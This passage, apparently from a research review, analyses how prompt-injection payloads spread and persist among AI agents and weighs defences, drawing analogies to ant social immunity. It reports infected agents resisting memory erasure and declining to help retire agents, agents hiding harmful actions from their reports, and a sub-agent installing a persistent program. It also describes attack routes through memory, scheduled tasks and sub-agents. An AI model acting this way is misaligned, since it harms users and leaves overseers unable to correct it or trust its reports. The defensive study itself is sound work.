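The 2.8% is hard to interpret. One of the attacks in that column is a compromised agent that puts instructions into its own replies. Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents this because injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but no forgery is needed, because the compromised agent still holds a valid key and its software signs whatever it writes. If Alice's assistant had signed the handoff document, the signature would have correctly confirmed where the document came from, and Bob's assistant would have had more reason to trust it. Paul and Nandy do not explain how their system catches such a message. Perhaps many of the test attacks imitated a colleague from outside, or perhaps receivers used the record of origin to reject text derived from an untrusted source.

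There are other reasons for caution. The filter checks every message that enters or leaves an agent, yet it made no difference to attacks between agents. The reported overall attack success rate with all four defences is 4.2%, but the rates in the last row of the table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types in each column. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all now old. The researchers refined their 50 payloads per attack type against the warnings in the prompt, but not against the signatures.

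Signing is probably more useful for containment than for recognising a malicious message. If an operator revokes an agent's key, every receiver that checks for revocations will reject the agent's messages, whichever channel they arrive through. The operator can then use the record of origin to find every message already sent that lists the agent as a contributor, and warn the recipients. The messaging software has to keep this record, because a model that summarises five messages can't be relied on to name all five authors, especially if it is compromised.

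### How compromise returns after removal

Ants have a reason to destroy an infected pupa instead of just carrying it away. Pull and colleagues point out that ants put their dead on rubbish heaps in or near the nest, where workers go regularly and can pick up spores. Honeybees drop corpses at random outside the hive and rarely meet them again, so removal is enough for them. AI agents are more like ants, because a replacement agent usually returns to the same files.

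*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) planted malicious rules in the workspace files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, then ran sequences of an ordinary task, an unrelated session and a second task. Claude Opus 4.7 acted on the rules in 27% of the tasks, but the rule was still in its file at the end of 97% of the sequences. In some cases, Opus recognised the rule as an attack, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it. This is reasonable caution when editing someone else's files, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a weaker model.

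Payloads can return through an agent's work as well as its memory. In one attack, a rule planted in the agent's memory file called for adding code that exposed a private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule on the first task in six of ten trials and on the second task in all ten, because the program it had written earlier already contained the code and served as an example. Deleting the rule from the memory file would not have removed the code from that program. The sample is small, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

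It is less clear how easily a payload gets into these files. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make agents overwrite their memory with text from outside, though they tried this only in an early exploration. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports success in 62 to 78% of attempts, depending on the model and on whether the agent was Claude Code or OpenClaw. The results may differ mostly because of how much effort went into each attack.

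#### Scheduled tasks

A payload in a list of scheduled tasks can become active again without the attacker or a new conversation. In Zha and Wang's tests, the timer triggered an infected agent, the software loaded its task list into the model's input, and the agent sent the payload to a shared channel. Other agents read it and saved it in their own lists. Starting from one message, the payload travelled three hops in each framework. It also crossed from one framework to another without adaptation.

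Zha and Wang analyzed the source code of the three frameworks and found 31 places where stored text could get back into the model's input. The text arrived as part of the user's request in 26 of them and as part of the system prompt in the other five. They report that agents obeyed text in the user's request more readily, but they give no figures. This is compatible with the success of identity files in *Mind Viruses*, which compared them with ordinary files that an agent could overlook, not with text that its software loads automatically, such as a task list. An operator who cleans only the identity file could therefore miss most of the places from which malicious text can return.

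#### Sub-agents

Many frameworks let an agent create sub-agents to share its work. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, tested what sub-agents inherit in OpenClaw. They told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw a keyword, then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they gave the sub-agent the keyword, it read out the file too, because OpenClaw had copied the main agent's context into it. The same thing happened with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework.

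A sub-agent keeps its copy when someone later cleans the parent. Cai and colleagues infer this from the design and did not test it directly, but it follows if nothing updates the copy. The sub-agent may also inherit the parent's login details and most of its tools. In another test, a sub-agent set a disguised program to start whenever the user logged in, which keeps running after every agent involved is gone. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, give sub-agents only a prepared prompt, so a payload passes down only if the parent includes it there.

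The order of removal matters because if an operator wipes an agent's files while its sub-agents are still running, one of them can write the payload back. A safer sequence would be to stop the agent's scheduled turns and outgoing messages, find and halt all its descendants, cancel the credentials any of them held, and only then clean the files and restart. The operator also has to check the machine for anything the agents installed.

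### Blocking re-entry

Zha and Wang propose a defence, RTW-A, that does not depend on finding every copy of a payload. A stored payload does damage in three steps: an agent writes it to a file, the software later loads the file into a model's input, and the model then takes a risky action such as sending a message or running a command. RTW-A is meant to interrupt this sequence at the step where doing so disrupts ordinary work least.

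The software seals the files that define an agent's identity and policies, so only an administrator can update them. It labels other files as tainted if their content came from outside or from an agent that had read untrusted text. It refuses to load a tainted file into a model that can still take risky actions. An ordinary program may still check or process the file, as long as it returns something like an error code and not the text.

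Memory is handled separately because agents have to learn something from their work. An agent can write any note, but the note goes into a waiting area that the software never loads automatically. The model cannot approve its own notes. The software accepts a note as trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, applies to a limited area, carries little authority and expires after a set time. A note that tells the agent what to do in future fails the format check.

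The last rule covers text that an agent reads for the first time, which may be malicious even though no agent has stored it. After reading anything untrusted, the agent can still summarise and analyse, but it needs approval for risky actions until someone resets its context or a check outside the model clears it. Bob's assistant could read the handoff document and summarise it for Bob, but could not save the instruction as trusted memory or pass it to another agent without approval.

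Zha and Wang prove that no stored payload can complete the chain under these rules. A payload either comes back from a tainted file, which the software will not load, or arrives from outside, after which the software blocks risky actions. The hard part is meeting the proof's assumptions. The software has to monitor every file load and every risky action, the labels have to survive restarts, and the files have to be clean at the start. An agent with direct access to the file system could bypass the rules unless the operating system also enforced them.

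The defence could be a considerable burden for agents that work together. It treats a message from another agent as untrusted, so an agent that has read one needs approval before messaging other agents. Reading and sending messages is most of what agents in a team do. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated and left ordinary work undisturbed, but they tested it on one framework and give no figures for completed tasks, requests for approval or added delay.

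Cai and colleagues suggest dividing a parent agent's memory into labelled segments and passing each sub-agent only the segments its role requires. They also propose a shared log of withdrawn items, which a sub-agent checks before relying on anything it inherited. If the operator withdraws a payload from the parent's memory, every descendant has to stop using it. A compromised sub-agent might skip the check, so they note that a stronger version would have the framework perform it. Cai and colleagues base these proposals on reasoning about the design, not on measurements, and leave open how to label memory accurately.

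Their third proposal is a registry that fixes each sub-agent's tools and powers when its parent creates it. The parent cannot grant anything it lacks, and nobody can change the entry later. This prevents a payload from gaining more access through persuasion. But it also seems to mean that an operator who suspected a running sub-agent could not withdraw a single tool, one of the milder measures, and would have to shut the sub-agent down.

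### Who can order isolation

Even among agents with one owner, the power to isolate other agents needs limits. Cai and colleagues had a main agent create two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin and one to track it, then told the reporter to terminate the tracker. It did so, although it had no authority over its sibling. A payload could remove an agent that monitors the others in the same way. Cai and colleagues would allow only the direct parent or the main agent to terminate a sub-agent, and would send any other request to the parent for approval. This works as long as the parent isn't compromised. If the main agent is compromised, a person or software that no agent can instruct must have the authority instead.

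When agents belong to different principals, no agent or owner has authority over the rest. A principal can shut down its own agent or tell it to ignore someone else's. The platform's operator can usually suspend an account or hold its messages, but it may have no access to the agent's files, which could be on the principal's own machine. A suspended agent might then carry its payload to another platform.

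Existing identity systems give outsiders a narrower power. Many web services issue access tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which has included a procedure for cancelling tokens since 2013. A company that has let a supplier's agent into its records can therefore end that access without the supplier's help. Certificate authorities also publish lists of certificates they have revoked, so that others stop trusting the associated keys. Both methods have gaps. Some tokens carry their own proof of validity, and a service that does not check with the issuer will accept them until they expire, so short lifetimes limit how long a cancelled token can still be used. Cancelling a token also blocks access only to the services that accept it, and does not remove the payload.

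Cai and colleagues note that conventional network security assumes fairly stable participants, such as administrators and long-running services, that receive their credentials before they start work. But agents create other agents while they run, often with little human oversight. Cancelling a compromised agent's credential is of limited use if its sub-agents hold others that nobody has listed.

If an agent has to be isolated within about one round of contact, there is no time to ask another company for permission, so the owners would have to agree on the rules in advance. One workable arrangement would let the platform hold an agent's outgoing messages immediately on reasonable suspicion, since it can release them later, and let the principal decide whether to wipe the agent's memory or shut it down.

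## Curing agents and spreading resistance

Cleaning and restarting an agent usually leaves it as easy to infect as before, so an outbreak in the pairwise model returns after a single clean-up. A lasting cure also has to make agents resistant. Some cures do this by spreading from agent to agent, as a payload does. They can reach agents that the defender does not control, but an attacker may be able to use the same route.

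### A cure that spreads

Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox for the simulated chats in which Gu and colleagues' malicious picture spread because nearly every search of an agent's album retrieved it. Cowpox counters that picture with a second one, the cure, which ranks higher in the same searches. The defender needs to control only a few agents, so Cowpox suits an open network where most agents belong to other people.

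A defended agent uses a language model to judge whether its replies are harmful. If they are, the agent adjusts the pixels of the picture that caused them until the search ranks the adjusted picture slightly above the original whenever the recent conversation contains the harmful sentence. The adjustment aims only to change the ranking, but it usually also removes the picture's harmful effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that this resembles how a model forgets an old task while learning a new one. The agent can also build the cure from a harmless picture, which makes sense if the malicious one contains nothing worth keeping.

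The cure replaces the malicious picture in the defended agent's album and spreads through ordinary chats. An infected agent that receives the cure still has the malicious picture, but its search now selects the cure, so its next chat is harmless and its partner receives the cure too. A healthy agent with the cure is also protected until its album fills up and discards the cure.

Whether the cure wins depends on two probabilities. Let e be the chance that an agent with the cure converts an infected partner, and h the chance that an infected agent converts a partner with the cure. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection dies out if e is greater than h, assuming that agents remember all their chats and never recover by themselves. Under those assumptions, every agent eventually catches one picture or the other. After that, the infected share i and the cured share c change only when the two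 kinds of agent meet:

change in i per round = −½ · (e − h) · i · c

The ratio of infected to cured agents halves about every seven rounds if e is 0.6 and h is 0.4, and about every two rounds if e is 0.9 and h is 0.1. How easily the malicious picture infects unprotected agents affects the size of the outbreak, but not which picture eventually displaces the other.

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox on 128 agents, four of which could produce cures. The attacker either altered a border around the picture or made small changes to all its pixels. The table shows results for cures built from the malicious picture.

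| Attack | Peak share infected: no defence / Cowpox | Infected at round 50: no defence / Cowpox | Infected at least once by round 32: no defence / Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower border | 99% / 74% | 94% / 3% | 100% / 91% |
| Wider border | 99% / 76% | 99% / 2% | 100% / 91% |
| Smaller pixel changes | 99% / 55% | 97% / 3% | 94% / 84% |
| Larger pixel changes | 100% / 69% | 94% / 2% | 100% / 90% |

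Nearly all the agents recovered, but most had been infected first. A defended agent can't make a cure until it encounters the malicious picture, which has usually spread widely by then. With 16 defended agents, the peak share of agents infected fell to about 40%. Adding defended agents would probably help more than improving detection. The language model that checked replies was right in only 85% of test cases, but a defended agent tends to encounter the same picture several times, which gives it several chances to catch it.

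Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtains the cure and adjusts it until it outranks the original and is harmful again. The altered picture caused a second outbreak when they released it at round 65, though with a much lower peak. They argue that the defender will always have the easier task, because a malicious picture has to rank first in the search and also make agents misbehave, whereas a cure only has to rank first. That is a good reason to think a better cure exists, but the defender may not find it in time, since each new attack can spread before a defended agent encounters it.

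### Cleaning each agent separately

Ma and colleagues object that a shared cure makes agents behave alike. If every agent's search selects the same cure, the agents stop showing one another different pictures, but the malicious picture remains in their albums. Wu and colleagues had also warned that conversations could become monotonous because agents kept choosing one or two cures.

Ma and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of the pictures agents retrieved. Entropy is zero if every search returns the same picture and rises as the results become more varied. Over 64 rounds, a population with Cowpox kept 41 to 60% of the entropy of a healthy one, compared with 27 to 29% for a population with no defence. The evidence from the agents' conversations is weaker. Under Cowpox, these drifted away from those of healthy agents but were about as varied on average. The loss of variety would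 matter most in a group whose members are supposed to contribute different information.

Their alternative, foresight-guided local purification (FLP), passes nothing between agents. Each agent examines itself before talking to anyone:

1. The agent simulates its coming conversations under several personas, which differ in such things as name, gender and personality. By default, there are four personas in two pairs. In each pair, one persona makes a plan, retrieves a picture from the agent's real album and asks a question, and the other answers.

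2. FLP measures how varied the results are. A healthy agent's personas tend to choose different pictures and talk about different things. If the album contains a malicious picture, they tend to choose it whatever their plans were, and their conversations become similar. FLP treats the agent as infected only if both the pictures and the conversations are less varied than thresholds taken from healthy agents.

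3. FLP estimates how old the infection is by comparing the simulated conversations with those from the previous round. A sudden change suggests that the malicious picture has just arrived. FLP then deletes the newest picture and the newest entry in the chat history.

4. If an infected agent's conversations have hardly changed, the malicious picture has probably been there for some time. FLP splits the album in half, repeats the test on each half and sets aside any half that looks healthy. It keeps splitting the suspicious part until that contains no more than three pictures, and then deletes them all.

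With an album of ten pictures, the last step narrows the search to five and then to two or three, so the agent can lose one or two harmless pictures along with a malicious one.

In simulations with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, FLP reduced the share of agents infected at least once from over 95% to at most 5.47%, which is seven agents. In most set-ups the share was zero, because FLP had removed the malicious pictures before the first conversation. With Cowpox, the share was usually close to 100%, but this measure understates Cowpox's effectiveness because it counts agents that later recovered. FLP also examines every agent, whereas Cowpox is meant for a defender who controls only a few. A company that runs all its own agents could use either, but on an open platform FLP would protect only the agents whose principals had installed it.

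FLP has a low infection rate, but it also has drawbacks. With four personas, it doubled the running time. In a test on 800 agents, it wrongly flagged about 6 to 7% of the healthy ones. If that rate held in every round, a healthy agent would be wrongly flagged about four times in a 64-round simulation and might lose pictures each time. In another test, FLP removed 97.7% of the malicious pictures but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones. Losing a fifth of a company's customer records would matter more than losing a few pictures from an album.

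Ma et al. and Wu et al. tested their defences only in simulations where agents retrieve pictures. Both defences depend on the malicious picture being retrieved in nearly every search. A payload in an identity file enters the system prompt without any search, so a cure could not outrank it. A payload that appears only in one kind of task might leave the agent's other conversations as varied as before, so FLP could miss it. FLP might also flag a healthy agent that does the same narrow job all day, unless someone set its thresholds using similar agents.

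### A paragraph of warning

A much simpler defence worked against written payloads in *Mind Viruses*. When the researchers added a paragraph to the end of the agent's identity file, the four action payloads stopped spreading. The paragraph explained that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and asked the agent to recognise such ideas, resist them and help stop them. It also told the agent to treat any request to do something and then pass it on to the next agent as a sign of infection, and to refuse it. A language model wrote the paragraph in a single attempt, and nobody refined it.

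The researchers then evolved payloads against warned agents. The model that wrote them had access to the full conversations, which showed why earlier versions had failed. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop, and most had failed to persuade even the first agent. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on. In the same set of experiments, one re-evolved version of the cryptocurrency advert, with much subtler instructions to spread, did spread over a single hop about 5% of the time. Even if it kept up that rate at later hops, each infected agent would need to contact more than 20 others to sustain an outbreak.

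This is a stronger test than most defences in this field have had, but it covered only the four action payloads and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The search also used no established methods for making a model ignore its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that such an attack might succeed, though they expect small changes to the warning would stop the attack.

#### Agents that cured others

In many conversations, the warned agent recognised the payload and persuaded the infected agent to remove it from its identity file. One infected agent replaced the payload with an account of how it had been deceived and a note to be suspicious of instructions in its own file. The warning had asked agents to help stop the spread, which may be why they tried to cure others as well as refusing the payload themselves.

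If such cures are common, far fewer agents need the warning. In the earlier pairwise example, an outbreak dies out only if more than 82% of agents are immune. Suppose warned agents are immune and also cure some of the infected agents they meet, whichever of the two starts the conversation. If they cure one in five, the outbreak dies out once 47% of agents have the warning. If they cure half, 29% is enough. These cure rates are illustrative, because *Mind Viruses* gives no count of cures. The calculation also assumes that cured agents can catch the payload again, but an agent that writes down what happened to it may become more resistant.

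#### Other kinds of attack

The warning should work best against payloads that contain explicit instructions to pass them on. Microsoft's relay message, for example, instructed each agent to choose another and forward the instructions. The payloads evolved in *Mind Viruses* also died out without explicit instructions of this kind.

Warning agents is likely to do much less against a payload that spreads without asking them for anything unusual. Gu and colleagues' malicious picture, for example, gave agents no suspicious request to refuse. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants passed the payload on in documents their principals had requested. A warned assistant might notice an instruction to include certain text in future documents, but it might also mistake the instruction for an office formatting rule.

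Many attacks don't need to spread. When Microsoft's testers had Charlie question Bob about his principal, nobody asked either agent to recruit another. The simple test in the warning would not have flagged the conversation, which exposed someone's medical schedule. It also would not flag a web page containing instructions for an agent to send money to a stranger. A warning against self-spreading instructions can keep one compromised agent from becoming many, but the operator still needs other defences against the first compromise.

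An attack may also remove the warning. The install script that spread through the private copy of Moltbook replaced the agent's whole identity file, where the warning would have been. A warned agent might well refuse to run the script, but running it once would erase the warning. Sealing the file, as Zha and Wang propose, would prevent this.

### Resistance that arose on its own

On Microsoft's platform, resistance appeared without anyone planning it. One agent, whose system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. The testers' attacks also prompted a discussion among the agents, which one agent turned into a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft, new agents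 adopted the same norms before facing any of the attacks.

This is a case study without a control group, and Microsoft gives no refusal rates. The agents kept a record of past conversations, so some may have become wary after being attacked and then used the manifesto's words to explain refusals they would have made anyway. The newcomers' refusals are better evidence because those agents had not been attacked before, but they may have been more cautious from the start. A proper test would be to run two copies of the platform, remove the manifesto from one, and send the same attacks to both.

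### How ants immunise one another

Ants also become resistant through contact with exposed nestmates. In earlier experiments, workers that had spent five days with a fungus-exposed nestmate were more likely to survive a heavy dose of the same fungus. To find out why, Konrad, Vyleta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Transfer of Pathogenic Fungus Promotes Active Immunisation in Ant Colonies*, exposed individual garden ants to a dose that kills about half of them and kept each with five untreated nestmates. The nestmates groomed the exposed ant and picked up some of its spores. After three days, fungus grew from the bodies of 64% of the nestmates tested, but only about an eighth as much as from the exposed ants. Only 2% of nestmates died of the infection within five days. Their tissue had also become better at inhibiting the fungus.

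The small infections seem to explain the protection. Nestmates that could see and smell an exposed ant but not touch it gained no protection, nor did nestmates that joined it two days later, when its spores no longer came off. Ants that received a small dose directly from the researchers became more resistant, as had nestmates that touched an exposed ant. A large dose left ants less able to stop the fungus than untreated ones.

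*Immunity in Society*, a commentary in the same journal issue, compares this to variolation, the old practice of giving people a small dose of smallpox. Unlike the weakened germ in a vaccine, the spores the ants pass on can still cause disease. In a mathematical model by Konrad and colleagues, the disease disappears faster and kills fewer ants than if the ants shared only protective substances, which suggests that the colony benefits despite the risk. They expect this result to change if a very small dose is enough to kill.

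AI agents have a safer option, because they can learn from a description. The paragraph in *Mind Viruses* protected agents without containing a payload, so it was closer to a vaccine than to variolation. A post that quotes a working payload in full to warn others is more like variolation. It doesn't seem worth the risk, since an agent can adopt a payload after reading it once and there may be no safe level of exposure.

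The ants' resistance was also specific to the fungus, and the nestmates became no better at stopping a bacterium. Agents that seem to have become resistant could therefore be tested with a different kind of attack. For example, agents on Microsoft's platform that had learned to guard private data might still have passed on a payload that contained no request for it.

Once enough members of an insect colony are immune to a fungus, the colony has herd immunity, and the fungus has trouble spreading even to members that are not immune. *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects* adds that in one ant species, queens that have become immune produce offspring with stronger antifungal defences. An operator can do something similar by adding a warning to the template used to start new agents.

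### Keeping payloads out of the channel

With Cowpox, nothing in the agents stops a payload from spreading the way a cure does, because they pass on whichever picture ranks highest in the search and never check what it does. The test with the altered cure showed that an attacker can use the defender's own picture as a starting point. Capturing one of the defended agents would help an attacker even more, because that agent's software can already make pictures that outrank the rest.

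An attacker could imitate a cure made of text. The infected agents in *Mind Viruses* rewrote their identity files because another agent told them to, which is also how they had become infected. An attacker could tell a healthy agent that its file is infected and offer a clean replacement that contains a payload. The experiments did not test this attack, but agents did accept a harmful deletion script when it looked like routine tidying. One cured agent also wrote itself a note to consult other agents when unsure, which would help only if the next agent were honest and would otherwise do harm.

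Agents already pick up bad practices from each other as well as good ones. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), 20 researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents that could edit their own operating instructions, and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. On Microsoft's forum, the manifesto spread, but so did a false accusation that the testers had planted.

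One safeguard is to let agents pass on an alarm but not the cure. An agent that receives an alarm could run a check like FLP's on its own memory, without storing any text that came with the alarm. A false alarm would then waste some computing and perhaps delete something useful, but it could not install a payload. Attackers could still send repeated false alarms to add to these losses, so a platform would need to limit how often one agent can trigger checks in another.

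Another option is to send any new instructions through the operator. Agents could report attacks to the operator, who would write the warning and add it to a sealed file in every agent. The warning would reach each agent directly, without passing through other agents that could alter it. The operator could also test it on harmless tasks first, as Shen and colleagues propose for their vaccines. On an open platform, no operator can edit everyone's files, but the platform could publish a signed notice and let each principal decide whether to install it.

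These rules would also block some useful learning. Zha and Wang's ban on notes containing instructions for an agent would keep out a payload, but also a lesson drawn from another agent's privacy manifesto. An agent that follows the warning in *Mind Viruses* should likewise refuse any message containing a request to pass it on, even if the message is a genuine alert.

Going through the operator also takes time. If agents held one conversation every five minutes, Gu and colleagues' malicious picture would reach nearly all of a 256-agent population in about two hours. Staff would have to notice the attack, then write and test a warning, and they might well finish too late. Operators can avoid some of this delay by installing a general warning in advance, but it will protect agents only from the kinds of attack it describes.

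## Whether a compromised agent can report itself

Staff could start work on a warning sooner if compromised agents reported themselves. A self-report is an agent's statement that it is, or may be, compromised. The agent is well placed to give one because it has read the payload and may still have a record of what it did next. But it has to answer using memory and instructions that the payload has already altered. Some sick ant pupae report themselves, although their nestmates kill them for it.

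### How sick ant pupae signal

Workers of *Lasius neglectus* unpack and destroy infected pupae in response to chemicals on the pupae's surface. These chemicals could be a cue, a by-product of illness that workers can detect, or a signal, which a pupa produces because workers respond to it. To find out which, Dawson and colleagues infected some pupae with a fungus, treated others with a harmless liquid, and left them all without workers for three days so that the infection could take hold. They then put some pupae of each kind with two workers and kept the rest alone.

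A by-product of illness should appear in every infected pupa, whereas a signal that takes resources to make should appear only when an infected pupa has workers nearby to respond. The table shows how many pupae the researchers analysed in each group.

| Type of pupa | Infected, with workers | Infected, alone | Healthy, with workers | Healthy, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker pupae (323) | 133 | 69 | 57 | 64 |
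| Queen pupae (103) | 45 | 19 | 20 | 19 |

Workers complicate the comparison because they leave their own chemicals on any pupa they touch. To separate the two sources, the researchers fed the workers for three weeks on glucose made with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon that makes up about 1% of natural carbon. The workers' surface chemicals then contained extra carbon-13, while those the pupae made did not. Normally, 4.4% of the fragments the researchers measured are heavy. If the share were 24.4% in the workers and 9.4% on a pupa they had tended, the pupa's figure would be a quarter of the way from 4.4% to 24.4%, so a quarter of that chemical would have come from the workers and the rest from the pupa.

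Earlier work had linked four chemical peaks to unpacking. Two of them, tritriacontadiene (p = 0.008) and tritriacontene (p = 0.036), increased, but only in infected worker pupae that had workers with them. The increase did not depend on how much fungus a pupa contained, so the fungus was probably not the direct cause. The increase was also not simply a side effect of the immune response. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 worker pupae, infection made the three immune genes they measured more active whether or not workers were present.

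Dawson and colleagues conclude that the pupae control the change, which makes it a signal. The experiment does not show how a pupa senses the workers. The workers may also handle infected pupae differently from healthy ones, and this handling, rather than the workers' presence alone, might trigger the change.

The researchers then tested whether the chemicals were enough to make workers unpack a pupa. They washed the chemicals off infected worker pupae that workers had already unpacked, and off healthy ones that workers had left alone. They then put one of the two extracts on each of a set of healthy pupae, in a dose of about what three pupae carry. Workers unpacked healthy worker pupae more often when the extract came from infected pupae, but the result was marginal, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0496. A two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, would have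 given about 0.1 and missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

Healthy queen pupae gave a clearer result (p = 0.0145, also one-sided), but it rests on only six unpacked pupae, five of the 35 treated with the extract from infected pupae and one of the 38 treated with the other extract. So the evidence that the chemicals alone cause unpacking is weaker than the evidence that pupae change these chemicals. It is also unclear which part of the mixture matters. One form of tritriacontene makes honeybees remove brood from their cells, but when the researchers applied it alone to 41 ant pupae, workers unpacked none of them.

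### Why queen pupae did not signal

Infected queen pupae did not change their surface chemicals, although the researchers had given them about ten times as many spores as the much smaller worker pupae. This might look like cheating, because a queen pupa could have many offspring if she survived, so hiding an infection might benefit her at the colony's expense.

Dawson and colleagues reject this explanation because the queen pupae were bringing their infections under control. The amount of fungus kept rising in worker pupae throughout the experiment, but in queen pupae it peaked and then fell almost threefold. Immune genes were also 35% more active in healthy queen pupae than in healthy worker pupae, which may have given the queen pupae a head start. On this account, a pupa signals when its own defences are failing, which would explain why the queen pupae didn't signal.

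The explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't include queen pupae that were failing to control the infection, so it can't show whether a dying queen pupa would signal or cheat. Workers would probably respond if she did signal, since they unpacked some healthy queen pupae that carried the extract.

The queens' rule would work poorly for AI agents. An agent that has removed a payload by itself may need no help, but the agent that sent it is still infected, and the operator needs to know.

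### When such a signal can evolve

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection can favour behaviour that harms the individual performing it. Under Hamilton's rule, such behaviour can spread if

r × b > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring relatives have because of the behaviour, c is the number of offspring the individual gives up, and r is how closely they are related. In most animals, full siblings have an r of 0.5.

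Suppose a signal leads workers to destroy an infected pupa, and that this protects relatives, who then have four more offspring than they otherwise would. If r is 0.5, the left side is 2. A worker pupa would have had no offspring anyway, so c is 0 and the signal can evolve. A queen pupa that would have 100 offspring if she recovered, and has a 10% chance of recovering, gives up an average of 10 by signalling. That is more than 2, so she should not signal. If her chance of recovery falls to 1%, she gives up only 1 on average, so she should signal. This matches Dawson and colleagues' expectation that a queen pupa would signal only once the infection had overwhelmed her.

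The example also shows why worker sterility matters so much. Colonies of *Lasius neglectus* have several queens, so nestmates may be less closely related than full siblings. But because a sterile worker pupa has so little to lose, it could still do better by signalling even if relatedness (r) were low.

### What could replace kinship in an AI agent

AI agents do not pass on genes, so Hamilton's rule does not apply to them directly, but both sides of it have rough counterparts. Training can take the place of relatedness by making an agent put its principal's interests and the safety of the group ahead of finishing its task. The operator can reduce what an agent loses by reporting if it pauses the agent, restores it from a clean copy and lets it carry on. The agent then loses only the work it has done since that copy, some of which may be recoverable.

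If an agent loses little by reporting itself, reporting is hardly a sacrifice. Dawson and colleagues mention termites that vibrate after exposure to a fungus, which prompts their nestmates to groom them and lowers their risk of infection, so the signaller benefits as well as the group. A compromised agent that reports itself and gets its clean files back is more like these termites than an ant pupa.

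A payload can weaken both an agent's training and its willingness to accept a pause. In *Mind Viruses*, a GPT-5.4 agent that had picked up the belief in AI welfare wrote in its memory file that machines should be protected from arbitrary memory erasure. When the researchers asked an infected agent for advice on retiring an outdated fleet of AI agents, it said it was not the right one to help and cited a pledge among agents to treat one another as having worth. These agents were not deciding whether to report themselves, but their responses suggest that an agent with such a belief would have a reason to keep quiet if it expected to be wiped for reporting itself.

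Even a willing agent may fail to deliver a useful report. It may not know it is compromised, the payload may include an instruction to stay silent, or the attacker may control its reporting channel.

### Agents that do not know

Some agents in *Mind Viruses* diagnosed themselves very well. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with a payload in its identity file described the text as a self-propagating worm that secretly altered the user's files. It noticed that the text used the threat of a memory wipe to create urgency, and it told the agent it was talking to what the payload would have had it do. This was almost an ideal self-report, but it went to a stranger rather than to anyone who could trace the source.

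Other agents could describe the payload just as openly but accepted it as their own aim. In one conversation, an infected agent told a newcomer that its identity file contained a scheme for passing on a cryptocurrency advert. It said the text used pressure, but that it had chosen to continue because it liked the idea of agents building a tradition. The newcomer warned that it would refuse anything deceptive or manipulative towards outsiders. It then read the payload, praised its honesty about using pressure, and copied it into its own identity file.

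Neither agent was hiding anything, and both might have sincerely answered no if asked whether they were compromised. But they could probably have said which instructions were in their files, who had sent them, and whether they planned to pass them on. Factual questions like these should work better than asking an agent whether it is compromised, because it can answer them without recognising the payload as an attack.

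A hint from outside can also help a compromised agent diagnose itself. In one case, after a warned agent had cured another agent, the cured agent listed the payload's methods in its own file, including false authority and the claim that no checking was necessary. It had read the same text before, so it had lacked a reason to see that text as an attack.

Some attacks contain nothing suspicious. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email is harmless if the approval is real and an attack if it is not, and the agent may have no way to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed policy will either let through some false claims or block some true ones. This problem also limits self-reports, because an agent that believes a false approval will honestly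 report that it handled an approved request. Its report can still help if it names the approval it relied on, because a person could then ask the head of department.

Agents are also bad at judging what their principals have allowed. In a test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, Llama 3.3 70B had a tool for sending email, but the user had asked only for a summary. The model sent a reply anyway 54% of the time when the incoming email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission, and 50% of the time when the email made no such claim. The model would therefore have made most of these errors without the false claim. An agent that doesn't notice it has exceeded its instructions is unlikely to report it.

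### Agents that keep quiet

An agent may also notice an attack and resist it without telling anyone. This protects its own principal but gives the rest of the group no warning. Search Engine World, a trade site, tested twelve AI assistants on a web page containing a hidden instruction. *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports that one obeyed the instruction and three warned the user. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that assistants that do not obey a hidden instruction often fail to warn the user about it.

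Training an agent to resist attacks can make it less likely to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version Meta had trained to ignore injected instructions. They gave both models about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asked for summaries, with an alert if anything looked suspicious. Neither model carried out the attackers' request to send an email, but the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A plausible reason is that SecAlign had learned to disregard such text altogether, even when the user wanted to know about it.

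The comparison covers one pair of models and includes only malicious emails, so it does not show how many harmless emails each model would have flagged. Still, it shows that testing resistance alone can be misleading. Both models would have scored perfectly on such a test, although one would have left the operator unaware of nearly half the attacks.

Attackers can also tell the agent to hide what it has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one example, an agent checking for urgent emails marked a message about an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

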